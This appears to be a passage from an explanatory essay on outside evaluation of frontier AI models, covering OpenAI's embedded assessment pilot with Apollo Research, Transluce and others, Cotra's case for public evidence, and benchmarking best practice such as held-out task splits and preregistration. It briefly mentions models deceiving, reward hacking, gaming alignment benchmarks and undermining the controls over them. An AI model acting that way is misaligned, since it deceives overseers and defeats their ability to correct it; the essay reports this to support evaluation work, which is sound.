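OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a fault in one of Heron's safety tests and the finding appears two months after launch, customers will have used the model for those two months without knowing about the fault.

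Transluce's project most directly tests whether a lab's measurements can be trusted. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to find out how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. An assessor who only reran those evaluations would reproduce their blind spots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, whether in training, evaluations or internal use. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if it reports no problems, readers should be able to tell whether OpenAI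 restricted the search.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

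Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to focus on auditing. Auditors normally check a claim against an accepted standard, as when an accountant checks a company's profits, but Cotra argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. For instance, a lab can report good results on alignment benchmarks when its training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's approach, in which a few trusted evaluators share mainly their conclusions. Those evaluators are still useful when the alternative is no outside access at all, but their private judgements give other researchers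 little to build on.

### Agreeing on methods

Shared standards are more promising for ordinary capability benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has written guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST guidance and is meant for independent evaluators.

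The network advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings. Testers should keep the settings fixed to compare models under identical conditions, but look for settings that suit each model to find out what it is capable of. Both kinds of score are legitimate, and much of the confusion about gaps like Heron's comes from comparing one kind with the other.

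A tester who searches for the best settings can overfit to the benchmark. The network suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, about 70% to 80% for tuning the settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This protects against an inflated score, but the score is less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. A benchmark of 500 tasks leaves 100 to 150 for the final test, which at a pass rate of 80% raises the standard error from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4. The network notes that the percentages are only a starting point and that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

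It also recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the reasoning effort and the version of the evaluation code, and keeping full transcripts. With records like these from both sides, the testing company could probably find out what caused the 8-point gap in Heron's scores. The advice also includes *preregistration*, which means agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. This would make it harder for evaluators to stop collecting data at a convenient moment or drop an unwelcome result, provided outsiders can see what they had agreed.

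One of the network's recommendations could make the check less independent. To detect a badly served model, the network advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. This is sensible, because a faulty server can make a good model look bad. But a tester who looks for faults only until the scores agree will tend to confirm the lab's figure even when it is too high. Testers should look just as hard for faults when the scores agree from the start.

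The network's document does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and studies of how much it helps people. The document leaves problems specific to agents mainly to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2. Neither document requires a lab to publish anything.

Another proposal is for the labs to agree on one method for each public benchmark and publish a jointly signed report with scores for current and retired models. Rerunning the retired models would matter most for measuring progress, because a lab could no longer make a new model look better by changing the setup. But agreeing on how to run the tests wouldn't remove errors like those OpenAI found in public coding benchmarks, and the models might still have trained on the questions. A single method could also suit one lab's models better than another's,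 just as CORE-Bench's standard scaffold favoured Opus 4.1 over Opus 4.5.

A stricter version would have an independent organisation produce the scores in launch announcements. The lab would submit a checkpoint at least a week before release, and the organisation would promise in advance to publish the results. This would stop the lab from rerunning a test until it liked the score. But if the lab still picked the benchmarks, it could keep choosing ones its model does well on. The organisation would also need a way to confirm that the checkpoint is the model customers will get, and would need to repeat the tests when the lab changes the prompt or the software around the model.
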